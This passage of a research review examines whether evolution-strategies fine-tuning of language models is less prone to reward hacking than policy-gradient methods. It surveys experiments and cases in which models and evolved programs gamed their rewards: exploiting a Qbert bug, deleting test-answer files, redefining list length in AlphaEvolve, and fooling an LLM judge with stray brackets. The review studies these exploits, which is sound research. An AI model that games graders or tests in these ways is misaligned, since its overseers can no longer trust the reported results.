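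One ESSA experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. As with the conciseness reward, a model can earn this reward with text that meets a rule about form but ignores the rest of the request. The ESSA-trained model satisfied 55.5% of the test prompts under strict scoring, compared with 48.3% for GRPO on the same adapters and 55.9% for PPO. GRPO on all the model's weights reached 69.2%.

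The test, a benchmark called IFEval, also scores answers by rules. If ESSA or GRPO had taught the model to satisfy the rules and neglect the content, the test score would have risen anyway. Korotyshova and colleagues report no separate measure of the quality of these answers, so the experiment could not have detected this plausible exploit. ESSA also generated about 14 times as many answers in training as GRPO on the adapters did (1,764,000 against 122,880), so it is hard to call this a test at equal effort.

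### Learned reward models

The two most relevant ES runs got their reward from a learned reward model, a neural network trained on human preferences to predict how much people would like an answer. Such a model learns features associated with good answers in its training data, such as greater length, and a language model can produce those features without giving better answers.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models for clinical counselling and creative writing on a reward model alone. The reward kept rising, but scores on outside benchmarks eventually fell, and patterns that the reward model scored highly spread to most of the answers. Detecting the same problem under ES would require an outside measure taken at several points in training.

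Korotyshova and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, a dataset of requests to an assistant, using the reward model ArmoRM. ESSA and GRPO both raised the reward. The team then compared the two trained models with the supervised model both started from.

| Measure on HelpSteer2 | Starting model | GRPO on adapters | ESSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length | 626 | 722 | 745 |
| Distinct-2 (variety of word pairs) | 0.201 | 0.733 | 0.613 |
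| Generation entropy | 0.642 | 1.973 | 0.735 |
| Relative parameter drift | 0 | 4.233 | 2.403 |

Length is the measure most closely tied to a known exploit. It grew by 19% under ESSA and 15% under GRPO, and the team sees no sign of disproportionate growth. That seems fair for both methods, although ESSA's increase was slightly larger. The rise in Distinct-2 probably reflects less repetition, which would be a real improvement.

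Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, tripled under GRPO and hardly moved under ESSA. Drift, the distance the adapter weights moved during this stage divided by the size of the change from supervised fine-tuning, was a little over half as large under ESSA as under GRPO. Both results suggest that ESSA left the model closer to its starting point. They don't show that ESSA's answers were better, since neither measure depends on what the answers say. They also can't isolate the effect of ES, because ESSA could only rescale directions that supervised fine-tuning had already created, while GRPO could change the adapters freely. The team also ran GRPO on the same restricted set of parameters, but reports that control only for mathematics, where it did much worse than ESSA (51.0% against 72.3% at best).

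The second run with a learned reward model used Mistral-7B and HH-RLHF, a helpfulness and safety dataset. ESSA overtook GRPO within the first hour and finished with a higher reward. Korotyshova and colleagues then had GPT-4o, which played no part in the training reward, compare answers from the two finished models on separate prompts. It preferred each model's answer 12% of the time and called the rest ties.

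ESSA's extra reward bought no improvement that GPT-4o could detect. ESSA may have mildly over-optimized, meaning it raised its reward in ways that did not improve the answers, or GPT-4o may have missed real differences, since it judged 76% of the pairs to be ties. If the test set held 100 prompts, only 24 comparisons would have been decided, and an even split of 24 is compatible with a true preference for either method in up to about 71% of decided cases. Korotyshova and colleagues reasonably read the result as parity, but parity with GRPO is not evidence that ES resists hacking, because GPT-4o could have given the same verdict if both models had hacked the reward equally.

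GPT-4o compared the two methods with each other, not with the starting model, so the comparison does not show whether quality rose or fell during training. The team did no human evaluation.

### Confidence calibration and quantized models

Cognizant's follow-up work includes a reward that a model could game more directly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* uses ES to make a model's claims about its own knowledge match its performance. The model answers a question and separately replies whether it knows the answer. Suppose a reward counted only how often that reply matched whether the answer was correct. A model that answers 40% of questions correctly and always replies "no" would match 60% of the time. It could raise this to 100% by answering every question wrongly, which would make its answers useless.

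The paper's measures would reveal a model that always replied "no", because its accuracy would fall sharply and its proportion of "yes" replies would drop to zero. The paper also reports a score from signal detection theory for how well the "yes" and "no" replies separate correct answers from wrong ones, and a model that always gives the same reply cannot do well on it. The ES-trained models had the highest accuracy and the highest signal detection score, ahead of PPO and GRPO.

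The gains also carried over to a different format, in which one prompt told the model to say "I don't know" when unsure. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the match between these replies and the model's actual knowledge was 59.9% before training, 65.1% after GRPO and 78.1% after ES. Reward hacking tends to produce a gain on the trained measure that disappears on a related one. Here the gain persisted, which is the best evidence among these ES runs that a model improved as its developers intended. GRPO also improved the match, so the experiment does not show that the two methods differ in how readily they lead to reward hacking.

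Cognizant has also applied ES to quantized models, which save memory by restricting weights to a coarse set of values. Rounding to those values can erase small updates, so the method, Quantized Evolution Strategies, carries the accumulated rounding error into later updates. Cognizant presents this as a way to adapt models on cheaper hardware, and its account of the method includes no test for reward hacking.

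### Direct measurements of hacking

A search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that directly measures reward hacking under ES or any other method that trains language models without computing gradients. No outside measure reported for the runs above fell while the training reward rose, but most of the runs had no outside measure that could have fallen.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the closest direct measurement, used GRPO to train models against a verifier, an automatic answer checker, that accepted some wrong answers. Over 20 short rounds of training, the verifier's acceptance rate on test questions rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the proportion of answers that were actually correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern. A second starting model, trained on a different mix of supervised examples, ended with 98.8% of its answers accepted and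 0.5% correct.

This result shows that an answer checker can be as easy to exploit as a length reward if it makes mistakes, so the safety of the Countdown and mathematics runs depends on how good their checkers were. It is weaker evidence about how models discover exploits. In the main experiment, 56% of the answers that the verifier accepted were already wrong before GRPO began, and GRPO reinforced this existing habit. Copies of the model with noisy weights, decoded greedily, would probably show such a common habit too, so ES could not avoid the exploit just by failing to find it.

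## Cases in which evolutionary search exploited its reward

None of the language-model runs above produced a confirmed exploit under ES, but evolutionary methods have often exploited their rewards elsewhere. How relevant those cases are to language models depends on what each method varies. Some methods search for the weights of a small, initially untrained neural network. Others edit programs and keep the versions that score well. Qiu and colleagues' method adds noise to the weights of a large model that can already do much of its task.

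### A scoring bug in Qbert

In the case closest to Qiu and colleagues' algorithm, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018, *Back to Basics*) trained networks to play eight Atari games with a simple form of ES from the 1970s. Each network had about 1.7 million weights, which started at random values. At every step the program made 798 noisy copies of the network, let each copy play one game, and replaced the weights with a weighted average of the 50 best copies. The reward was the game score. The networks always took the action with the highest output, which is the counterpart of greedy decoding in a language model.

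In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and is supposed to finish one level after another. ES found two ways to score without doing so. In one, the agent waits until an enemy is next to it and jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies. The agent loses a life, but the points for the kill earn it a new one, so it can repeat the cycle. (A retelling by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, differs on this detail: in their version, the game does not count the jump as a lost life.)

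The other exploit used a bug that nobody had reported. After completing the first level, the agent hops around, apparently at random. The game doesn't advance to the second level, and the score climbs to nearly a million before the time limit. The previous record was about 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues. The researchers found both exploits by watching the trained agents play.

The trained network did not exploit the bug reliably. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested it in 30 games with slightly different openings, 22 ended with a low score. The exploit also appeared late in training. After the equivalent of one hour, the best of the three Qbert runs averaged 8,000 points. After five hours, one run averaged 263,242 and the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The exploit would have gone unseen if the runs had stopped at one hour, and the ES runs on language models may likewise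 have ended too early to show one.

The team also ran its own implementation of the ES that Salimans and colleagues used, which is closer to Qiu and colleagues' because it estimates a gradient from all the copies instead of averaging the best ones. Its best Qbert run averaged 12,775, so none of its three runs exploited the bug. But one exploit in three runs against none in three is too little evidence to show that the two versions differ.

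### A controller that exploited a learned simulator

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot in a scenario from the game Doom. They recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained neural networks on the recordings to predict what happens next, and then trained the agent entirely inside the resulting simulator. The reward was the number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100. The controller, the part of the agent that chose its actions, had only 1,088 weights. Ha and Schmidhuber trained it with CMA-ES, the relative of ES that ESSA uses, with 64 copies per step and 16 games per copy.

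In early experiments, the controller moved in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games, or made fireballs disappear as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Such tricks were easy to find because 1,024 of the controller's 1,088 inputs came from the simulator's internal memory, which a human player never sees. The simulator was also unreliable in situations that the random recordings did not cover.

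The exploit creates a gap between a controller's scores in the simulator and in the real game. To close it, Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulator more random. The simulator samples each next moment from a range of predicted possibilities, and a temperature setting controls how widely it samples. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the simulator | Steps survived in the real game |
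|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller survived almost the whole simulated game but did no better than random play in the real one. It scored best in the real game at 1.15, and at 1.30 the simulated game was so hard that the controller learned less. The result at the lowest temperature, 0.10, overstates the controller's role in the gap between simulated and real scores, because the simulated monsters never fire at that setting whatever the agent does. Every controller therefore gets a near-perfect score without having to dodge.

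CMA-ES added noise to the controller's weights throughout, which did not prevent the exploit, but noise in the simulator reduced it. Weight noise favours behaviour that survives small changes to the controller, while simulator noise favours behaviour that survives changes in the surroundings. CMA-ES also adjusts the size of its weight noise as it runs, so it can narrow its search around a fragile solution. Qiu and colleagues keep the noise size σ fixed, which may make such solutions harder to reach.

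The nearest language-model equivalent is ESSA's training on learned reward models, which are also neural networks and are likely to be least accurate on text unlike their training data. The main difference is that ESSA starts from a model that already writes good answers.

### Evolved programs that passed their tests

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes from researchers who work on digital evolution. Several involve GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by making random edits to their code and breeding from the versions that pass the most tests. One faulty program was meant to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted.

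In another project, the tests compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in text files. One candidate program deleted the files, and the test code then gave every candidate a perfect score. The researchers became suspicious when many perfect scores appeared at once, read the code, and found that the programs were still broken.

In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to find software that controls the brakes when an aircraft lands on a carrier, aiming to stop the aircraft quickly with little mechanical stress. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied forces so large that the simulator's number format overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero.

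These methods are less like ES than the Qbert agent is. GenProg breeds from individual programs, so one candidate that deletes a file can be enough to establish the exploit, whereas ES never adopts a single copy outright. The cases are more useful for comparing rewards. In Qbert and the aircraft simulator, the exploit scored far higher than any legitimate solution the search had found. In the conciseness task, no exploit scored higher than the right answer.

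### AlphaEvolve, where a language model edits the programs

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, also searches over programs, but a language model makes the edits. The model receives some of the better programs found so far and writes modified versions, an evaluation function scores each version, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*).

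Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and they call reward hacking a frequent failure pattern. AlphaEvolve cannot alter the evaluation function, but it writes the programs whose output that function scores. One participant reported that AlphaEvolve had defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for that type.

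As a made-up example of how that could work, suppose the task is to fit as many spheres as possible around a central one. The evaluation function checks the program's list of spheres for overlap and awards a point for each item. A program could return a special list that contains one sphere but gives its length as 600. The overlap check would examine one sphere and find no overlap, and the program would score 600.

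The mathematicians noticed hacks by inspecting the programs' constructions and pictures as well as the programs' scores. The developers also added a critique agent, a language model that checks an experiment for known loopholes before it starts. It caught many common loopholes, but Bäuerle and colleagues report that new hacks still often appeared during the runs.

AlphaEvolve does not change the language model's weights, so it does not test the effect of weight noise. Its hacks come from the model's knowledge of Python, which random changes to a game-playing network could not supply, but the noisy copies of a language model in an ES run do have that knowledge. In Qiu and colleagues' ARC-AGI experiment, the model wrote Python functions, and a copy that returned a trick object could have earned a high reward if the checker had accepted it.

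### Population size, training length and starting point

The two weight-search cases differ from the conciseness experiment in several ways that could affect hacking.

| | Qbert | Doom simulator | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights searched | 1.7 million | 1,088 | About 7 billion |
| Starting point | Random | Untrained | Instruction-tuned language model |
| Noisy copies per step | 798 | 64 | 30 |
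| Trials per copy | 1 game | 16 games | 2 questions |
| Exploit's reward against honest behaviour | Much higher | Higher | Equal |

A larger population is more likely to include a copy that finds an exploit in any given step. If one noisy copy in a thousand finds it, a population of 798 will find it in about 55% of steps, and a population of 30 in about 3%. Over 1,000 steps, however, the smaller population would still find the exploit about 30 times. A small population therefore delays discovery, but prevents it only when the exploit is much rarer than one in a thousand.

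Finding an exploit matters only if the update moves the model towards it, and the two versions of ES respond about equally strongly to a single lucky copy. In Chrabaszcz and colleagues' version, the best copy always has about 8% of the total weight, so its noise moves the model about 8% of the way towards that copy. In Qiu and colleagues' version for language models, a copy that scores far above 29 equal ones has a z-score of about 5.4. With the learning rate at half of σ, as in the conciseness runs, its noise moves the model about 9% of the way. Whether a shift of that size makes the exploit more common depends on how precisely the weights must be set for the exploit to work, which is the question behind the smoothing hypothesis.

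Training length also matters. The Qbert bug appeared only in the longer runs, and the agent had to learn to complete a level before it could reach the bug. A one-symbol answer requires no skill, so the 1,000 steps of the conciseness runs may have been enough to find it. That many steps may not be enough to find an exploit that depends on new abilities.

The starting point is probably the largest difference between these cases and fine-tuning a language model. A randomly initialized network has no tendency towards the intended behaviour, so search moves it towards whatever raises the score, whereas an instruction-tuned model already gives sensible answers most of the time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement-learning experiment in which only the starting model changed. OpenAI researchers trained agents to play Minecraft, starting from models that had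 learned by imitating videos of human play. A glitch in the game's recipe book let an agent trigger the reward for making an item without making it. The agent that started from the general model learned to use the glitch, but the one that started from a model specialized in the first few minutes of play, when people make basic tools properly, did not.

The Minecraft result suggests that a good base model can protect against an exploit whatever the training method. This helps explain why ES hacked in Qbert but not in the conciseness task. It can't explain why GRPO hacked in the conciseness task, because GRPO and ES started from the same model.

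### How often, and compared with what

Qbert and the Doom simulator show that ES is not immune to reward hacking, since a search over noisy weights can settle on an exploit even when the network always takes its highest-rated action. They don't refute the claim that ES hacks less often than policy gradients, because case reports are weak evidence about rates. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions after asking researchers for surprising results, so the collection leaves out runs in which nothing odd happened. Bäuerle and colleagues give the number of AlphaEvolve experiments but not the number that hacked. The total number of Qbert runs is known, but it is only three.

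Comparisons with reinforcement learning are just as limited. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 further anecdotes, many of them from reinforcement learning, and the exploits look much like those found by evolutionary search. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, a reinforcement-learning agent circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. Its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players. The Qbert agent that kept luring enemies off the pyramid behaved similarly.

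Dharna and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms "routinely discover similar exploits", citing two walking robots. An evolutionary method found that a six-legged robot could flip over and walk on its elbows, and a method that combines reinforcement learning with a search for varied gaits found that a humanoid could slide along on its hips. Both methods were designed to find as many kinds of movement as possible, including ones that kept the feet off the ground, so these gaits were arguably what the researchers had asked for. The examples show that both methods can produce strange solutions, but not that they hack their rewards equally often.

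On Qbert, the comparison suggests that ES is more prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement-learning researchers had long used the game as a benchmark, and the record was about 24,000 points until ES found the bug. But the ES runs used 400 processors for ten hours each and counted every point in full, whereas some reinforcement-learning methods cap the reward for any single event. Earlier methods may have missed the bug because of these differences or by chance.

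## Does noise in the weights smooth exploits away?

Weight noise did not stop evolutionary search from exploiting Qbert's scoring bug or the simulated Doom game. Qiu and colleagues claim only that it makes exploits harder to settle on. They argue that a hacked model usually has few good models around it, so the average reward of its neighbourhood would be low even if the hacked model itself scored highly. The mathematics is sound, but it only helps if exploits are more fragile than honest solutions, and the evidence for that is thin.

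### The average over a cloud of copies

Let R(θ) be the reward of a model with weights θ. ES climbs the smoothed objective, the average reward of the noisy copies around θ:

J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)]

A short derivation gives its slope without using the slope of R. Call the position of a copy z = θ + σε. The copies are densest at θ and thin out with distance along a bell curve p(z), and J is the sum of R(z) × p(z) over all positions. Moving θ slides the bell curve across the landscape but changes no position's reward. The slope of J therefore depends only on how the bell curve changes, and its derivative with respect to θ is p(z) × (z − θ)/σ², which equals p(z) × ε/σ. Putting this into the sum gives the identity that Salimans and colleagues use:

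∇J(θ) = (1/σ) · E[R(θ + σε) · ε]

The reward R is used only as a number that multiplies the noise, so it can have any shape, even one with sudden jumps. Suppose a model has one weight, and its reward is 1 when the weight exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The reward is flat on both sides of the threshold, so its slope doesn't show which way to move the weight. The slope of the smoothed objective does, because the smoothed objective equals the share of copies above the threshold. That share is about 0.1% when the centre is 3σ below the threshold, 2.3% at 2σ, 16% at 1σ and 50% at the threshold itself.

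Under greedy decoding, a language model's reward stays constant across small changes in the weights and jumps when a change is large enough to alter the output. Suppose a model starts its answer to "3 + 5 =" with "The" at a probability of 0.45 and with "8" at 0.40. Greedy decoding picks "The", and the model writes "The answer is 8." A change in the weights that moves each probability by 0.01 leaves the answer unchanged, so the conciseness reward stays at −15. A slightly larger change puts "8" ahead, and the reward jumps to 0. ES therefore learns something only if its noise changes the reward of some copies of the model.

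*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the slope of J changes by at most 2/σ² per unit of distance, even when the reward jumps, as right-or-wrong accuracy does. Halving σ quadruples this limit, so J can follow the jumps more closely.

If the copies all land on one plateau, ES has no slope to follow. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) analyses the case in which the true reward is constant and the scores differ only because of measurement noise. The weights then take a pure random walk. With the learning rate at half of σ, as in the conciseness runs, 1,000 steps with 30 copies would move a typical weight about 2.9σ from where it started. On a steady slope, the average update points straight uphill, but each update still has a random part. A solution that ES finds early in a run therefore has to withstand this drift as well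 as the noise in the copies, so drift is a second way ES could lose a fragile exploit.

GRPO avoids the plateaus by sampling. If the model writes "8" 40% of the time, a small change in the weights can raise that to 41%, and the average reward rises a little. According to Qiu and colleagues, sampling averages over answers but does not guarantee a smooth reward in weight space, whereas ES smooths the reward there directly. They expect the advantage of ES to grow as models become larger or more certain of their next token, because both make the reward more jagged.

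### Smoothing as a penalty on curvature

An approximation shows what J favours. The reward of a noisy copy is roughly the reward at the centre, plus a slope term proportional to ε, plus a curvature term proportional to ε². Averaging over the noise removes the slope term, since positive and negative noise cancel. The curvature term survives because ε² is never negative and averages 1. The result is

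J(θ) ≈ R(θ) + (σ²/2) · tr H(θ)

where H, the Hessian, is the table of all second derivatives of the reward. Its trace, written tr H, is the sum of the curvatures along every weight. At the top of a peak the reward bends downwards, so the trace is negative and J is lower than R. The sharper the peak, the larger the deduction. Given two peaks of equal height, ES prefers the broader one.

The approximation assumes a reward without jumps, but under greedy decoding the reward does jump as the weights change, so the approximation describes a smoothed version of it at best. It also fails when many small curvatures add up to a large total, which can easily happen in a model with billions of weights. The exact average over the noise is more reliable, and for a simple peak it has a closed form.

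### How fragile an exploit would have to be

Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 1 at one exact setting of the weights. Moving away from that setting lowers the reward along a bell curve in k directions, the fragile ones, and does nothing in all the others. Let the width of the bell curve be 10σ, so that moving 10σ in one fragile direction cuts the reward to about 61% of the peak. Noise of size σ is small by comparison, and averaging over it multiplies the reward by 1/√1.01 for each fragile direction. The smoothed reward at the peak is therefore

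1.01^(−k/2)

With 10 fragile directions, this is about 0.95, so the noise hardly matters. With 1,000, it is about 0.007, so the exploit almost disappears from the objective that ES optimizes. The curvature approximation also gives 0.95 in the first case, but it gives −4 in the second, which is impossible for a reward that is never negative. The table shows how the result depends on the width of the peak.

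| Width of the peak | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 0.59 | 0.005 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 10σ | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.007 | about 0 |
| 100σ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.007 |

This partly supports Qiu and colleagues' intuition. Weight noise can erase a solution that looks quite tolerant in any single direction, if it is fragile in enough of them. But noise also degrades honest solutions, such as a model's method for solving arithmetic puzzles, because they depend on the weights too. Smoothing works against exploits only if they are fragile in many more directions than the competing honest solutions, or much more fragile in each.

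The number of extra fragile directions an exploit must have before ES prefers the honest peak depends on the rewards. If both peaks are 10σ wide and the exploit earns twice the honest reward, it needs about 140 more. If the exploit earns 40 times as much, roughly the gap between the Qbert bug and the earlier record, it needs about 740 more. In the conciseness task, the exploit and the best honest answer earned the same reward, so any difference in fragility could have determined which one ES preferred.

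### Good models also have poor neighbours

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that when ES trains large language models, every noisy copy can score worse than the central model, step after step, while the central model keeps improving. The pattern appeared across models, tasks and modalities. This counts against treating low-scoring neighbours as the mark of a hacked model, since the models that ES trains should then have good ones. The team is mostly from Cognizant AI Lab and includes Qiu.

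The distances involved suggest how an update can improve the model even when noise makes a typical copy worse. With 30 copies and a learning rate of half σ, the random part of one update is about 9% as long as the displacement of a single copy. The reward lost to curvature is proportional to the square of the distance, so the update loses about 1/120 as much reward as a copy does. If noise lowers a typical copy's reward by 0.12, it lowers the updated model's reward by about 0.001. The useful part of the noise adds up in the average because high-scoring copies tend to share it. Dailey and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which exploring a high-dimensional space makes the copies worse but still reveals good directions, and combining those directions produces a local improvement.

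This weakens the idea that ES keeps only solutions whose neighbours also score well. It is still consistent with the mathematics of smoothing, since J can rise while every copy scores below the central model. The developer keeps the central model and discards the copies, so an ES run can end with a model, possibly a hacked one, that scores well while its neighbours do not.

### Toy landscapes and a walking robot

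The idea that ES seeks robust solutions comes from *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017). They compared ES with finite differences, a method that estimates the slope at a single point by making tiny changes to each parameter. They began with five landscapes with only two parameters, so that they could draw the path each method takes.

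In the Narrowing Path landscape, the reward increases along a ridge that gets steadily thinner. Finite differences follow the ridge to its end. ES with σ = 0.12 stops partway because too many copies would fall off the sides, and it gets further with less noise. If the end of the ridge were an exploit, stopping early would be the protection that Qiu and colleagues describe. But ES would also miss an honest solution there, and Lehman and colleagues note that it never finds the best parameters on such landscapes.

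The other landscapes show that smoothing can also help ES reach places that finite differences cannot. On Fleeting Peaks, ES with σ = 0.16 skips a series of small local peaks and goes straight to the best region, while ES with σ = 0.002 gets stuck on the first peak, as finite differences do. On Gradient Gap, a strip with zero reward separates the start from a better region. ES with σ = 0.18 crosses the strip because some copies land on the far side, but finite differences cannot cross it. A higher-reward region beyond such a gap could be an exploit, so ES might reach exploits that a local method never would.

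The Donut landscape has a broad hill with a hole of zero reward at its top. With σ = 0.16, ES centres on the middle of the hole, where the centre scores zero but the copies around it score well. With σ = 0.04 it avoids the hole, and with σ = 0.002 it sits at the hole's edge, as finite differences do. So a high average over the copies does not guarantee a good model at the centre.

Lehman and colleagues then tested whether the effect appears in a larger problem, a simulated humanoid robot that has to walk quickly and efficiently. The controller was a network with about 167,000 weights. They trained ten networks with each of three methods until the networks scored about 6,000 points:

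- ES, with σ = 0.02.
- A genetic algorithm, which copies the best networks with random changes and does not average them. Its noise was about nine times smaller, because larger noise made its training unstable.
- TRPO, a policy-gradient method that came before PPO and adds no noise to the weights.

The researchers made 1,000 noisy versions of each trained network, ran each version 100 times, and divided the versions' median score by the original's score. With noise of σ = 0.02, the ES networks kept significantly more of their performance than networks trained with TRPO or a genetic algorithm (p < 0.01). TRPO produced more robust networks than the genetic algorithm, even though only the genetic algorithm perturbs weights. Noise in the weights alone is therefore not enough to produce robustness, and averaging over noisy copies seems to be what matters.

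The test used the same noise size that ES had trained with, which favors ES, and it measured only whether the robot kept walking. The task contained no known exploit, so the experiment cannot show whether robust networks hack less. Qiu and colleagues nonetheless cite it to support their claim that ES is inherently less susceptible to hacking. The experiment did show that ES finds weights that tolerate noise, but Lehman and colleagues left open when such tolerance is useful and only speculated that it might carry over to other kinds of disturbance.

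A later note, *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020), appears to contradict them. It proves that the difference between the ES estimate and a finite-difference estimate shrinks to zero as the population grows. However, the finite-difference estimate in the proof uses perturbations as large as those of ES, so only the effect of subtracting the centre's reward from each score vanishes. The two results are consistent if ES follows the slope of the reward at one point when the noise is tiny, and the slope of the reward averaged over nearby weights when the noise is larger. It is unknown how much noise a language model would need for this averaging to blur out an exploit. Qiu and colleagues' σ of 0.001 is large enough to change answers, because ES could not have learned anything otherwise, but it may still be too small to blur out an exploit.

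### Theory on flat minima

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the curvature argument in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*. Zeroth-order methods, which include ES, use only a function's values, not its gradient. The paper minimizes a loss, so sharp solutions are narrow valleys instead of narrow peaks. It shows that when several solutions share the lowest loss, zeroth-order optimization approaches the one with the smallest total curvature.

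One of their examples has many equally good solutions, some balanced and some lopsided, and the balanced ones are the flattest. Ordinary gradient descent does not change the imbalance, while the zeroth-order method reduces it at a rate proportional to the square of the noise. With noise of 0.1, the imbalance halves in about 35 units of training time (learning rate times number of steps). With noise of 0.001, the size used on language models, the same formula gives about 350,000. The example is far simpler than a language model, but it shows that a preference for flat solutions can be too weak to matter within a training run.

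The theorem is hard to apply to this question. It covers convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys, and it requires several orders of smoothness. A language model's reward under greedy decoding is neither convex nor smooth. The theorem also limits the size of the noise, and the limit shrinks as the number of parameters grows. If the smoothness constants were equal, the limit for a model with 7 billion weights would be about 0.00000005, some 20,000 times less than the noise Qiu and colleagues used. The number of steps in the theorem's guarantee grows with the fourth power of the number of parameters.

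The experimental results are mixed. On two classification problems with 10,000 parameters, the zeroth-order method found flatter solutions than gradient descent, with similar loss and accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters, to classify short texts by sentiment or topic. Both methods reduced the curvature, but in most cases gradient descent ended with less total curvature, lower loss and higher accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suspect that large learning rates also push gradient descent towards flat regions. This is a direct comparison on a language model, though it used supervised training rather than reinforcement learning.

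### Penalizing sharpness in policy-gradient training

If exploits tend to be sharp, a penalty on sharpness should also reduce hacking in methods that sample tokens. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to the squared length of the reward's gradient, which is long when small changes in the weights alter the reward a lot. They compute the penalty from the difference between the gradient at the current weights and the gradient after a small step along it.

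The theoretical argument is that if the true reward changes gradually between similar answers, a proxy reward that changes abruptly between them must be wrong about at least one. A flat maximum makes such pairs unlikely, so the proxy should be more accurate there. The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise and a meaningful distance between answers, and language models have neither directly.

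In one experiment, they measured sharpness while training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. They used GRPO with a KL penalty and periodically reset the penalty's reference to the current model. At checkpoints they tried 32 random perturbations of the weights and recorded the largest drop in reward. They also measured how well the reward model's preferences matched those of a stronger reward model, which they treated as ground truth. In each cycle between resets, the gradient first spiked while the reward climbed quickly. After the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the reward model's errors fell together. This is the closest published measurement to the one needed to test the smoothing hypothesis, and it links flatness with an accurate reward. But all three quantities also change with the stage of training, so the experiment does not show that flatness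 caused the accuracy.

The clearest case of hacking came from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The team trained two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO. In one version, a rule checked the answer. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was shown the correct answer and scored the response from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each trained model actually solved.

| Training | 0.5B model, rule | 1.5B model, rule | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge |
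|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When trained with the judge and no penalty, the larger model fell from solving 37.5% of problems to 1.9%. In these runs, the team saw models fool the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient norm grew as the hacking began, as expected from a sharp exploit. The gradient penalty prevented the collapse and did better than the KL penalty in every column, although the smaller model still solved fewer problems with the judge (41.0%) than with the rule (56.2%).

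The gradient penalty also prevented a milder problem on a harder mathematics benchmark, where a model trained without any penalty kept improving on the easiest questions but got worse on the hardest after the first 250 steps. Ackermann and colleagues count this decline as a form of reward hacking, which is a broader use of the term than most.

These results are encouraging for the smoothing hypothesis because they show that a sharpness penalty can suppress exploits in language models. They don't show that ES applies a penalty of similar strength. In some experiments, Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best penalty weight for each model. In ES the equivalent weight is σ²/2, and developers choose σ to make training work. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that a proxy may have maxima that are flat but wrong, in which case the penalty could cause reward hacking, though they did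 not observe this.

### A loophole that flatness did not close

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving the problem. They measured its true reward on versions without the loophole. Besides ordinary training, they tried both Ackermann and colleagues' gradient penalty and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an older method that favours flat solutions.

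| Method | Peak true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Restricted directions (rank 5) | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

Both flatness methods slowed the decline, but after two passes the true reward was zero in all three cases. The flatness methods would have looked like a partial fix if they had been measured only after one pass. The conciseness runs with ES were measured only once, at the end of 1,000 steps, so ES could also be slowing the decline rather than preventing it.

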